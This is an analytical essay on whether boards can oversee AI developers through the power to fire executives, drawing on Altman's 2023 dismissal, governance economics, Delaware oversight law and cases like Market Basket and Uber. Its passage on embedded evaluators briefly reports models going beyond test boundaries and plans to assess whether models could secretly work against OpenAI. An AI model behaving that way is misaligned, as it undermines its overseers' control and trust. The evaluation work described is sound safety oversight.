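Sutskever's evidence also needs some caution. He testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. At the trial he valued his stake at about $7 billion. This gave him a reason not to damage the company, though it is hard to see why it would have led him to invent failings in his own memo.

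### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes.

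WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, and that the old board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons. This confirms that the directors acted because of concerns about Altman's candour, but doesn't establish that he had misled them.

The review also found that the directors did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

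The testimony is in some tension with this. McCauley talked about the rising stakes for AI safety, and Murati told Altman during the crisis that the directors just did not want his "hand on agi". But a director can object to what a chief executive says about a safety review without thinking that the model is dangerous. Most plausibly, no particular danger prompted the directors to act, but concern about safety made candour matter more to at least some of them.

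WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Very little conduct obliges a board to fire a chief executive, but directors may dismiss one they no longer trust. The finding therefore does not establish whether the dismissal was right or a mistake.

Taylor and Summers endorsed the decision to rehire Altman and expressed full confidence in him. Altman rejoined the board, which also added three new directors. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Taylor and Summers had joined the board through the settlement that brought Altman back, and the public has only their summary of the evidence. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but also said he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

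### The directors had the legal power

The dismissal appears to have been valid. The nonprofit's board governed the whole organisation, and the four directors who dismissed Altman were a majority of its six members. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion. The employees' letter attacked the directors' process and judgement, and Altman's allies spent the weekend trying to get the directors to resign. They would hardly have needed those resignations if the dismissal had been void.

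The best counterargument concerns the directors' care rather than their authority. They had a duty to inform themselves, but they acted without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side. Under the business judgment rule, however, a hurried decision can still be lawful. Murati's attempt to rehire Altman also did little to change the legal position, since the board had appointed her and responded by replacing her.

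### Whether they used it competently

Nearly everyone who has spoken about how the board carried out the dismissal has criticised it. WilmerHale found that the directors rushed and gave key stakeholders no warning. Sutskever agreed that they had rushed, and blamed their inexperience in board matters. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and said nobody had ever given him a clear explanation, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Murati said the way the directors handled it caused "complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*.

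The directors had reasons for secrecy. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Interviewing Lightcap, Kwon and Yoon would have meant asking Altman's subordinates whether he lied, and one of them might have told him. The directors could also have lost their majority. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever had discussed her leaving the board with Altman, and had supported it at least at one point. If a director friendlier to Altman had taken her seat, their four votes out of six would have become three.

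But secrecy cannot excuse the directors for giving the public only a vague account after the announcement, when they had nothing left to hide from Altman. They did explain themselves to Murati, who told Altman on the Sunday night that they had taken her through all their reasons, but by then she was working for his return.

Choosing Murati as interim chief executive without securing her public support was probably the directors' most damaging mistake. She had told them that she didn't want the job unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati had to do much of that herself, and said that she was waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that "she was the wind". Both were partly right, because the directors needed Murati to vouch for them and she needed evidence that she could defend to the staff. The directors should have settled this with her before they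 dismissed Altman on Friday. They may not have seen the need, since Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

### Whether a better-run dismissal could have lasted

If the board had investigated first, it could have given the staff evidence, briefed Microsoft and announced a successor ready to defend the decision. Murati was the main source of the complaints and the first person to sign the letter against the board, so her public support alone might have changed how colleagues reacted. The employees also objected to the process, which suggests that a better one would have won over some of them, though it is hard to say how many. Signing the letter alongside nearly everyone else, with a job offer from Microsoft available, was also a weaker commitment than resigning.

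Nadella could have made Microsoft's offer, which gave employees a way to go on working for Altman, even after a perfectly conducted investigation by the board. Brockman and three others had left or were reportedly leaving on the first day, before the worst of the confusion. Murati, who knew the complaints against Altman as well as anyone, still said she had wanted him to stay. Years later she said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not returned. She had helped to bring him back and had reason to defend that choice, but Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, came to the same view. He testified that the company would have been destroyed, and called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary".

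One could also argue that the structure worked until the directors gave in. They removed Altman against his will, ignored Microsoft's wishes and appointed two interim chief executives in turn. Altman and Brockman had lost their board seats, so when Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, could still have outvoted him. No court or shareholder overruled them. On this view, Altman returned because the directors decided that keeping him out was not worth the consequences, and more determined directors could have decided otherwise.

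This is right about the directors' legal position, but it makes their choice sound freer than it was. If they had held out and most of the staff had followed Altman to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have kept its authority over what was left of OpenAI, while the same people built similar systems at a company where it had no vote. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have disliked both that outcome and Altman's return. Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission makes more sense if the company's work would have stopped, but Microsoft had offered to keep it going.

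The directors did not give in completely. D'Angelo remained, Altman stayed off the board for more than three months, and the review went ahead. In court, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about the conditions for his return, which the lawyer said included the departure of the old board and a new one vetted with Nadella's approval. Altman said that he came back at the board's invitation. The two accounts are compatible, since a board under that much pressure may invite someone back on his terms.

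Better preparation would have improved the directors' chances, but it is impossible to tell from one episode how much. They failed at several things within their control and also faced an investor that could hire the company's entire staff, and either of these alone might have defeated them.

### A dispute about candour, not about a model

Altman's dismissal did not test whether a board can veto a model's release, because the directors did not dismiss him for releasing a dangerous system or refusing an order to stop one. The employees who threatened to resign over his dismissal might have accepted a three-month delay to a release, because he would have kept his post and they would have had nobody to follow elsewhere. Or they might have resisted the delay, particularly if a competitor was about to launch. The episode is poor evidence either way. It is relevant to a veto mainly if a chief executive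 defies one, because the directors may then have to resort to dismissal.

These events are better evidence about the threat of dismissal itself. The board of an AI developer was willing to fire its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. In the earlier launch example, an expected penalty of 15 was enough to prevent a launch worth 10. If the executive expected a nine-in-ten chance of being promptly reinstated without penalty, the expected penalty would fall to 1.5. Altman did suffer some penalty, since he lost his board seat for a time and went through an investigation. Still, an executive with a loyal staff and a willing outside employer had less reason to fear a board after that week than before it.

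## What the board gets to know

Directors cannot fire a chief executive over a decision they never hear about. Directors usually meet only a few times a year, and most of what they know about the company comes from the executives they may have to judge. Helen Toner has said that OpenAI's board could not rely on what Altman told it.

### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, on Twitter, and that Altman always had a harmless-sounding explanation when they raised a concern. Hetzner (2024) reported these claims in the Fortune article *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* and noted that OpenAI did not respond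 to a request for comment.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises three more examples from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which meant that OpenAI's investors would not receive its profits. Altman said that he did not benefit from the fund.

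These accounts come largely from people who wanted Altman gone, and he later testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board. His intentions matter less to what a board can control than they did in court, because directors are equally uninformed whether an executive lies to them or forgets to tell them something.

The examples also differ in how likely the directors were to find out. ChatGPT's release was public, so the board lost the chance to object beforehand but could still ask Altman to answer for it. For the test in India, the directors depended on somebody telling them. Most safety decisions at an AI developer are more like the test in India. Outsiders do not see a company continue a training run after a worrying result, or start using a new model internally.

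### Why an executive may tell a tougher board less

Even a reasonably honest executive has a reason to keep information from a strict board. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, model a board that both advises and monitors a chief executive, who knows something about the company's projects that the directors don't. Sharing that information gets the chief executive better advice, but informed directors also monitor more intensively and may impose a project the chief executive dislikes. Independent directors are tougher monitors, so the chief executive has more to lose by telling them. Shareholders can therefore do better with a board that is friendlier to management, because the chief executive tells it more.

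Directors in this model interfere with the choice of project but do not fire anyone. The result therefore applies at least as directly to a board that can veto a release as to one that can only dismiss executives. Executives usually lose more by being fired than by being overruled, so the threat of dismissal should give them an even stronger reason to keep quiet, but this inference goes beyond the model.

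In the earlier launch example, the executive gains 10 from launching early and loses 100 if dismissed, and the board has a 50% chance of discovering what happened. Suppose the executive can also hide the unfinished tests. Hiding them cuts the chance of discovery to 10%, but the executive loses 6 through the effort and bad feeling among the staff.

| Chance that the board acts on a discovery | What the executive does |
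| --- | --- |
| Below 15% | Launches early and hides nothing |
| 15% to 40% | Launches early and hides the unfinished tests |
| Above 40% | Waits for the tests |

If the executive can't hide the tests, a board that is 30% likely to act prevents the early launch. If hiding is possible, the executive gains 10 from the launch, loses 6 by concealing the tests and faces an expected penalty of 3, so launching early still yields a net gain of 1. The 30% board gets the same early launch as a 10% board and is much less likely to find out about it. A strong enough threat still prevents the early launch, but a moderately strong one can lead the executive to launch anyway and conceal the tests from the directors.

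Several things can prevent this. The executive has little reason to hide anything if they badly need the directors' advice or want much the same things as the directors. The directors may also have other sources. If staff or auditors kept the chance of discovery at 40% even when the executive tried to hide the tests, hiding them would never be worth 6. Adams and Ferreira also compare companies that have one board with those that have two. If one body advised and another monitored, an executive could consult the first without alerting the second, provided that the advisers kept what they heard to themselves.

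Directors can also discourage executives from withholding information. If they require a test report before every release, they can infer from a missing report that something is probably wrong. They can also punish concealment more severely than the decision itself. In the example, if the board always fired an executive it caught hiding the tests, the expected loss from hiding them would be 16, more than the launch is worth. OpenAI's directors did something like this when they dismissed Altman over a lack of candour.

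But fear of a tough board is a poor explanation for what Toner described. By Sutskever's account, most directors were still friendly to Altman when OpenAI released ChatGPT. An executive may also neglect to inform a board because the board seems harmless. Adams and Ferreira warn about what could happen when a board becomes stricter, and OpenAI's history before 2023 neither confirms nor refutes their theory.

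### Inspections and complaints

A board that cannot rely on its chief executive needs other ways to find out what is happening. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways the US Congress can oversee federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and then responds to the complaints. The paper argues that Congress preferred fire alarms because they were more efficient, since legislators only spent time where somebody had reported a problem. Congress therefore rarely checked agencies systematically, which made it seem to have lost control of them.

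Complaints appeal to part-time directors for the same reason, but the people who could complain about an AI developer are in a weaker position than an agency's critics. Interest groups don't work for the agency they complain about, whereas the people most likely to notice a skipped safety test are the company's own staff, whose careers depend on its executives. OpenAI's directors received detailed complaints in 2023 only because Sutskever and Murati, two of the company's most senior people, chose to bring them.

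Former employees should find it easier to speak, but until 2024 OpenAI gave them a strong reason not to. Hetzner describes exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they disparaged the company. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, said he had signed one only to keep his equity and that it also barred him from disclosing the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, gave up his equity to avoid being bound. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed and that he had not known about it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, he said the company removed the clauses in May 2024.

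It is unclear whether these agreements stopped anyone from talking privately to a director, but they discouraged public criticism that might have alerted directors to a problem. If Altman did not know about the clause, the case also shows that an important fact can fail to reach even the chief executive.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives some staff a more direct route to the board. It requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report concerns anonymously. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses.

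Staff may still be afraid to use such a channel. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Employees who believe him will be less likely to report anything, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

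Complaints also depend on somebody recognising a problem. If testing gradually becomes less thorough over a year, nobody may complain, because each step looks normal to the people taking it. Routine inspections are better at finding this kind of decline. Suppose engineers change safeguards 1,000 times a year and an internal audit team checks 50 of those changes at random. If ten changes broke the company's rules, the team has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If only one did, the chance is 5%, however dangerous that change was. A board therefore needs inspections to find bad habits, and complaints to find rare but serious violations.

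It also matters who the inspectors report to. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* describes inspectors general as federal agencies' internal audit officers. They report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. Directors can similarly have the head of internal audit report to a board committee and require the committee's consent to dismiss that person. If the chief executive appoints the auditors and edits their findings, the directors are again relying on the chief executive for information.

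### A legal duty to find out

Delaware law requires directors to make some effort to inform themselves. The state's Court of Chancery said in *In re Caremark* (1996) that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting to them on whether the company is obeying the law. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors can be liable if they never set up such a system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it.

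For years shareholders almost never succeeded with these claims, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. Listeria in its products had killed three people in 2015. According to the complaint, Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular time for the directors to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received several worrying test results, but the board minutes contained no record of them telling the directors. Blue Bell pointed out that government inspectors visited its plants and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court held that this was not enough because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors needed their own system to monitor it.

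The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not regularly discuss it and that employees had no way to bring safety complaints to the board. After the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The court allowed the main oversight claim to proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

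Boeing's board could have dismissed Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, at any time, but it did not remove him until 23 December 2019, 420 days after the first crash and 288 days after the second. The directors might not have acted sooner with better information, but without it they had little chance of questioning his assurances between the crashes. Both companies' cases settled before trial, so the shareholders never had to prove their allegations.

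The *Caremark* duty is still very hard to enforce. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. A mediocre reporting system usually protects the directors, even if it fails. Shareholders must also give specific facts before they can question witnesses, and often have to piece these together from board minutes. If they win, the money goes to the company, not to the people it harmed. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, so enforcement there depends mainly on state attorneys general.

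How courts would apply the duty to AI is also uncertain. Blue Bell and Boeing sold products whose safety the law already regulated in detail, and judges are more reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk. New AI safety laws should make AI developers easier to compare to those companies. But directors could satisfy the duty with a regular safety report that executives write themselves, which would not give the board an independent source of information.

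In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty to watch for serious problems in their areas and report them upwards. A head of safety who knowingly kept a serious violation from the board could therefore be sued personally, although the claim would be as hard to prove as one against a director.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could give directors an independent source of information, and they have already found problems that companies missed or had not disclosed. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

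Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, speak directly to staff and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. This is close to what a board would need to know about its executives. But Anthropic also says there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

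Faculty's independence is also open to question. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is funding the work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. The day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and would use its own funding.

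OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table combines details from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
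| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

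As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will examine models and tests, but a board that relies on its power to fire executives needs to know what those executives decided and why. A second assessment, which OpenAI and Transluce plan to carry out in early 2027, comes closest to providing this because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

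Much of the argument over these arrangements has been about what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not want approval over full reports and only removed confidential information. The companies also discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, which could make staff less willing to talk.

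Who the evaluators report to inside the company has received less attention. In October, CNBC listed the reporting structure among the unanswered questions. The November agreements provide for publication and for work with OpenAI's researchers, but the published descriptions do not mention separate reports to the directors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, so the directors may still receive the findings through the board committee described in that accord. It is unclear whether they would hear from the assessors in person or get a version that executives had already edited.

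At companies listed on US stock exchanges, the board's audit committee hires the outside financial auditor, sets its pay and receives its reports directly. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could do the same with safety evaluators. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the committee as the nonprofit's means of overseeing safety decisions, so it would be a natural recipient of their reports. Trade secrets would be no reason to withhold anything from the committee, even material the public cannot see, since directors are entitled to see the company's confidential information and have a duty to protect it. The committee could also question evaluators without the chief executive in the room.

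## Whether a dismissal can be carried out and made to last

A board that knows what its chief executive has done still has to replace that person and keep them out. OpenAI's directors kept Altman out for less than a week. Boards in other industries have dismissed many more chief executives, and economists have used those dismissals to estimate how reluctant directors are to fire one.

### How often boards dismiss chief executives

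Boards of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, fire about 2% of their chief executives each year, according to the finance professor Lucian Taylor in The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011). Taylor said there was no benchmark for judging whether that figure was too low. He tried to supply one in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010).

In Taylor's model, directors do not know how able their chief executive is and learn gradually from the company's results. If replacing someone cost nothing, a board would do it as soon as it expected a newcomer to do better. Real boards wait much longer, so Taylor estimates how expensive a replacement would have to be to justify the wait. The average board behaves as if replacing its chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million.

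Some of that $200 million is a real cost to the company, such as severance pay. But Taylor attributes most of it to entrenchment, meaning that directors keep people whom shareholders would rather see fired. He estimates that ending entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3% if nothing else changed. He acknowledges that other things might well change, because shareholders may accept a friendly board to attract a talented chief executive. The $200 million figure also depends on the model, so any reason for hesitation that the model leaves out will make replacement look more expensive than it is.

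Counting dismissals also misses executives who leave before anyone forces them out. In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2021) estimate how many departures would not have happened if the company had performed well, without sorting them into forced and voluntary. Suppose that 8% of chief executives leave each year at companies with excellent results, and 14% leave across all companies. Poor performance would then explain the difference of six percentage points, which is 43% of all departures.

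Jenter and Lewellen estimate that 38% to 55% of chief executive departures are due to poor performance, well above the share that researchers classify as forced. This suggests boards are less timid than Taylor's 2% figure implies. If many chief executives resign because they expect to be fired, the threat of dismissal is effective even though these departures aren't counted as dismissals. However, the method cannot identify which individuals left for this reason or whether a director said anything to them. Jenter and Lewellen also find that boards seem to learn slowly about a chief executive's ability.

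Boards also sometimes fire executives for things the executives don't control. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, by Jenter and Kanaan, examined 875 forced and 2,490 voluntary departures between 1993 and 2009 and found that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs when their whole industry did badly. By the same logic, the long AI boom protects the chief executives of AI developers.

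All this research concerns financial performance, which directors can follow in the accounts and, at a listed company, in the share price. It is weak evidence of how boards would act on safety, because safety results are harder to judge and a reckless decision may raise revenue.

### Why success weakens the board

Chief executives usually have some say in who joins the board, so it is puzzling that boards ever control them. In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) attribute that control to bargaining, open or tacit, between the chief executive and the existing directors over who will fill each vacancy. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how much better the directors think he or she is than any likely successor.

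If the directors believe the company is worth 100 under its present chief executive and 90 under the best available replacement, they may give up as much as 10 to keep the chief executive. The chief executive can bargain for part of that in higher pay and part in the appointment of a sympathetic director, who will ask fewer questions next year. After several good years the board is therefore less independent, even though its legal powers haven't changed. The gap narrows after several bad years, and the directors can then insist on tougher colleagues.

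A later survey by the same economists, Hermalin and Weisbach's *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (2003), found that boards appear to change with the chief executive's bargaining power, and that a board's make-up is correlated with its decisions about replacing the chief executive. These correlations don't establish that independent directors cause dismissals, because a chief executive who is already weak will find it harder to keep independent directors off the board.

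Success at an AI developer usually means more capable models as well as more revenue, so the chief executive's bargaining power is likely to be greatest when the models are most capable and a bad safety decision could do the most damage. Safety failures reduce that power only if the directors see them as a sign of the chief executive's poor ability.

OpenAI in November 2023 is a partial exception because departures from the board had left the remaining directors with enough votes to remove Altman despite the success of ChatGPT. But the directors had not narrowed the gap between him and his likely successors, and they learned after firing him that staff and investors thought it was wide.

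The example also suggests that a board can strengthen its position by finding or training a successor. If the company would be worth 97 under that person, the chief executive can extract only 3 in concessions.

### What makes dismissal expensive at an AI developer

An AI developer depends on researchers and engineers whom rivals want to hire. It can manage the loss of one or two, but each person's decision to leave depends on what colleagues do. Someone who would happily work for a new chief executive may still leave if most colleagues do. A public letter, like the one at OpenAI, shows employees how many others are prepared to go.

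Employees also have money at stake, because much of their pay comes in shares or similar interests in a private company, which they can normally sell only when the company arranges it. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff were expecting to sell some of theirs at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt, which gave them a financial reason to want him back even if they had no opinion of him.

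Investors and suppliers of computing power have a different kind of influence, because the company needs them repeatedly. Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied it with computing power. A supplier that dislikes the new chief executive can honor its existing contract but refuse to expand it, which may be enough to stop the next large training run.

A board can prepare for much but not all of this. The table lists some possible preparations, drawn mainly from what went wrong in 2023.

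| Source of the cost | What the board could do beforehand | What it could not prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff leaving together | Get to know senior researchers; gather evidence it can show them | Resignations, or a rival's offer to hire everyone |
| A share sale that depends on the executive | Agree terms that survive a change of chief executive; avoid acting just before a sale | Buyers offering a lower price |
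| Investors and compute suppliers | Sign longer contracts with more than one supplier | A refusal to invest again |
| No agreed successor | Choose an interim chief executive who has agreed to serve and knows the likely reasons | The candidate changing sides |

Chief executives, however, control many of these preparations. They negotiate with the suppliers and decide which of their colleagues the directors meet. If a board first asks about successors during a dispute, it more or less reveals that it is planning to dismiss the chief executive. It is easier to ask every year, when relations are good, and to explain that a chief executive may fall ill. Directors can then get to know several candidates openly and without insulting anyone.

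### Market Basket's two dismissals

Market Basket, a family-owned grocery chain in New England with about 90 stores and over 30,000 employees, dismissed the same chief executive twice, which makes it an unusually good test of how much a board's preparation matters. Arthur T. Demoulas was popular with staff and customers because he paid decent wages and kept prices low. He was also hostile to oversight, and told the directors in 2012 that there was "only one boss in the company".

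In June 2014 a relative changed sides in a long family feud, which gave Demoulas's cousins a majority of the votes. They replaced two directors, and the new board fired Demoulas for refusing to give it information or meet its members. In a later case, *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, the judge found that he responded by leading a walkout and a customer boycott (Laster, 2026), though Demoulas denied any part in them. Many suppliers stopped filling orders. All the stores eventually closed, and the losses nearly bankrupted the company. In August the cousins agreed to sell their shares to Demoulas and his three sisters for $1.6 billion, and he returned as chief executive.

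The people who fired Demoulas sold the company because workers and customers had made it too expensive to own without him. No court overturned the dismissal.

The sisters soon had the same complaint as the cousins. Together they own 60% of the company and he owns 28%, according to NHPR's *Market Basket board had authority to remove Artie T. Demoulas, judge rules* (2026), and between 2019 and 2023 they put three outside directors on the five-member board. In August 2024 these directors asked him for budgets, a vote on building projects above $10 million and the chance to hear from other managers. They also asked him not to celebrate the 2014 walkout and ruled out his children as successors. He did almost nothing in response, and in January 2025 he asked each director in turn whether they would fire him despite the company's strong results.

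To prepare, one of the three directors asked a possible interim chief executive whether he would serve, and two of them consulted a retired manager about the risk of another walkout. In April they heard that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. The directors hired lawyers and three public relations firms, drafted letters and press statements, and formed a committee that excluded the one remaining director they expected to warn Demoulas. In late May they suspended Demoulas on full pay, along with his lieutenants and his children.

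Other executives ran the business during the suspension while a law firm interviewed 24 current and former employees. The firm concluded that Demoulas had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for another walkout and boycott. His lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to rally support until the company got an injunction against them. The directors also received death threats. After mediation failed, the board dismissed him on 9 September, 104 days after announcing the suspension, and made the chief financial officer interim chief executive.

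This time the dismissal lasted. Laster upheld it in April 2026 and noted that the company was performing well. In June Demoulas said he would not appeal, according to Boston 25 News' *Ex-Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas won’t fight court ruling*, although his spokeswoman still called his removal a coup. The company has a new president, Chuck Casassa, quoted in the same broadcaster's *Tewksbury-based Market Basket receives prestigious recognition*.

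Preparation probably helped a lot. The directors removed the likely organisers of a walkout before it started, and had an investigator's report before they made the dismissal final. In 2023 OpenAI's directors announced a final decision first and left the investigation to their successors. If they had suspended Altman instead, employees who wanted evidence would have had a reason to wait for it. But Altman could have called Microsoft just as easily while suspended.

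The Market Basket directors also had advantages that an AI developer's board would lack. The company owns the property under about 80 of its stores and would keep it if employees resigned. No competitor offered to hire the entire workforce under Demoulas. An AI developer would keep its trained models and contracts if its researchers left, but it might have trouble building the next model. The sisters were also patient, and more than six years passed between their first new director joining the board and the dismissal. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time.

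Laster accepted that Demoulas was a good operator and that the directors did not remove him over problems with the business, but still found that the business judgment rule protected them. Lawyers writing on Mondaq read the ruling to mean that directors may act on credible risks without waiting for harm. If they are right, a Delaware board could dismiss the chief executive of a profitable AI developer over a dangerous plan before anyone was hurt.

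### Investors force out Uber's founder

At the ride-hailing company Uber, the pressure came from investors. In February 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment there, and the company hired outside lawyers to investigate its culture. Travis Kalanick, the founder and chief executive, went on leave in June. A week later five large investors, who together held about 40% of the votes, demanded that he resign, and he did so the same day.

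The investors did not have a majority, so they could not vote Kalanick out. But Uber was losing a lot of money and would need more, and he faced a long public fight with the people most able to provide it. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for his return, but they were a small share of the workforce, and no investor was offering to employ them under Kalanick elsewhere. A group of executives ran the company until Dara Khosrowshahi took over at the end of August.

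Even so, Kalanick remained a director and kept the right to fill other board seats. Benchmark, one of the five investors, sued him over those seats in August, and in September he appointed two directors without consulting the rest of the board. The dismissal lasted, but he still had influence over who would supervise his successor.

Uber's investors pushed for the chief executive's removal, whereas Microsoft resisted the one at OpenAI. The side with the money does not always win, since Market Basket's majority owners supported the dismissal in 2014 and lost. In both failed dismissals, at OpenAI and at Market Basket in 2014, the people the company needed every day were ready to stop working, buying or supplying. At Uber, and at Market Basket in 2025, too few of them did.

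A board might learn from Uber to talk to investors before dismissing a chief executive. But investors in an AI developer are more likely to help remove a chief executive who endangers their money than one who makes them money quickly by risking other people's safety.

### Whether the successor decides differently

According to Laster, Market Basket's new chief executive now gives the board the timely information and access to other managers that it wanted. The board's complaint had been about one man's behavior, so replacing him resolved it.

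A safety decision may depend less on an executive's character than on the pressures of the job. Suppose a chief executive releases a model early because a rival is about to launch, the investors expect growth and the staff want to see their work in use. A successor will face the same rival, investors and staff, and might make the same decision.

The successor has, however, learned that this board fires people. In the earlier launch example, a board that was 10% likely to act on a discovery could not prevent the early launch. If the dismissal convinces the successor that the chance is 40%, the expected penalty rises from 5 to 20 and the successor waits, even if they have the same values and ambitions as their predecessor. A failed dismissal has the opposite effect.

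Directors can make a successor less likely to repeat the disputed decision by asking candidates how they would have handled it and by changing the incentives that come with the job. If the directors keep a bonus tied to launch dates, it will push even a cautious successor towards the same choice, and they may have to dismiss that person too.

### Founders who control the votes

A board has almost no power to dismiss a chief executive who controls a majority of the shareholders' votes. Meta has ordinary shares with one vote each and a second class with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chair and chief executive, owns enough of the second class to cast roughly 60% of all votes, although he owns a far smaller share of the company. Meta warns investors in its annual reports that he can decide the outcome of shareholder votes, including the election of directors.

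Meta's directors could still vote to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his shareholder votes to replace them with directors who would reappoint him. Shareholders with enough votes can remove directors easily. At Market Basket, Demoulas's sisters removed one of his allies from the board in January 2025 by signing a written consent, and they removed another in August. If Demoulas had owned 60% of the company and his sisters 28%, he would have removed the three outside directors instead.

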